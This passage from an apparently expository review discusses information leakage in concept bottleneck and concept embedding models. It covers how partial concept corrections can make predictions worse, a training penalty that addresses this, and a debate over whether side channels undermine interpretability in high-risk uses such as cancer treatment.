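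### Corrections that stop partway

L_int tests the label predictor only when every concept has its true value, but a doctor or birdwatcher will usually correct just a few. Verghese and colleagues studied the effects of such partial corrections.

They first prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to benign leakage and still get much worse when a user corrects it. In a version of their example, the correct score is 1 point for a labelled concept C plus 3 points for an unlabelled property U. The side channel stores whether U differs from the predicted concept Ĉ, and the label predictor combines this with Ĉ to recover U.

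Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, but the encoder predicts 0 for the concept. The side channel stores "same", so the label predictor correctly decodes U as 0 and predicts a score of 0, when the correct score is 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still stores "same", so the label predictor decodes U as 1. It predicts 1 + 3 = 4, and the error grows from 1 point to 3.

If the encoder gets the concept wrong 5% of the time, localization holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits. This gap shrinks towards zero as errors become rarer, but increasing the number of points for U can make the harm arbitrarily large. The example shows that the two conditions are not enough, but it does not count against L_int, which would penalise this model heavily.

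The bird experiments show a limit of L_int. Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each list, and then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average task loss ever rose above its level with no corrections.

| Training | Change in loss, all concepts corrected | Worst increase along the way | Harmful orders | Species accuracy |
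|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% |
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| With L_int and a penalty on harmful steps | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

With L_int, correcting every concept slightly improved the predictions on average, but in most orders the model got worse at some point along the way. The extra penalty in the last row addresses this. In each training step, it picks a random set S of corrected concepts and one further concept i, and adds

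max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected).

The penalty is zero unless the next correction makes the answer worse. The penalty can change the label predictor and the side channel but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce it by distorting the concepts.

The 51.4% of orders that remained harmful may overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful even if it increases average loss only slightly. Concept errors were slightly higher with either form of training than without it, although the penalty undid part of the increase caused by L_int. The orders were random, so a user who chooses which concepts to check might see more or less harm.

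### What a reader of the concepts can no longer see

Parisini and colleagues are concerned with high-risk uses, in which a person needs to know why a model gave its answer. If the label predictor uses information outside the named concepts, those concepts no longer fully explain its prediction. Responding well to corrections does not solve this problem, since Concept Embedding Models can do so even when they leak severely.

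The cancer example from earlier shows how both can be true. Suppose a model recommends surgery when 2 × (aggressive tumour) + z is above zero, where z comes from a side channel. One patient's tumour is aggressive, but z is −3 because the network has detected signs that the cancer has spread. The total is −1, so the model does not recommend surgery. Changing the value for "aggressive" always moves the total by 2 in the expected direction, so the concept works as it should. But the doctor can't see that z decided the case, or tell whether z reflects the cancer or something irrelevant, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

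Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, because when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either and is less accurate. This reply conflates explaining why an answer is correct with explaining how the model reached it. A hard, independently trained model with a simple label predictor leaves out some of the reasons a treatment is correct, but a reader can recompute the model's answer from its concepts, which isn't possible with a side channel. A doctor who wants to catch the model's mistakes may prefer a less accurate model whose reasoning is fully visible, while one who mainly wants the best recommendation may not.

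Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines interpretability. That is a fair criticism of many papers, but one testable definition is whether someone who sees only the concepts can work out the model's answer. The Sidechannel Independence Score comes close to measuring this. The 22-concept test instead used concept ROC-AUC, the intervention curve and the largest weights, and a model could do well on all three while its side channel determined many of the answers.

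CTL and ICL, the scores of Parisini and colleagues, don't show whether the label predictor uses the extra information or whether anyone is worse off as a result. If applied only to the hybrid model's 22 concept units, they could also be close to zero and miss any extra information in the 500 unlabelled units.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may raise safety concerns, but sets aside shortcuts, where a network relies on misleading patterns, as a problem of neural networks in general. The experiments with noisy images make it hard to dismiss every safety concern this way. Scalar models recovered fully once the experimenters had corrected every concept, but Concept Embedding Models did not, so the extra information caused that failure. MixCEM reduces the problem, which supports the case for controlling leakage, but hospitals would need evidence from their own scanners and patients.

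The two sides are closer on concept vectors than they first appear. In the abstract of their first preprint, Parisini and colleagues reported strong evidence that Concept Embedding Models leak substantially whatever their training settings. In the published abstract, these models are a case study, and their task leakage is "present by design". The revised paper says that they "may be ill-suited for high-risk applications". The revised wording treats task leakage as a choice that favours accuracy, while the earlier wording presented it more as a defect.

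Parisini and colleagues still report inter-concept leakage and alignment leakage as additional problems. The definition of benign leakage gives a reason to agree about inter-concept leakage. If belly colour has its own label, a copy of it in the vector for "black wings" only repeats information already covered by the concept list. The copy also weakens localization, because it remains when someone corrects the belly colour.
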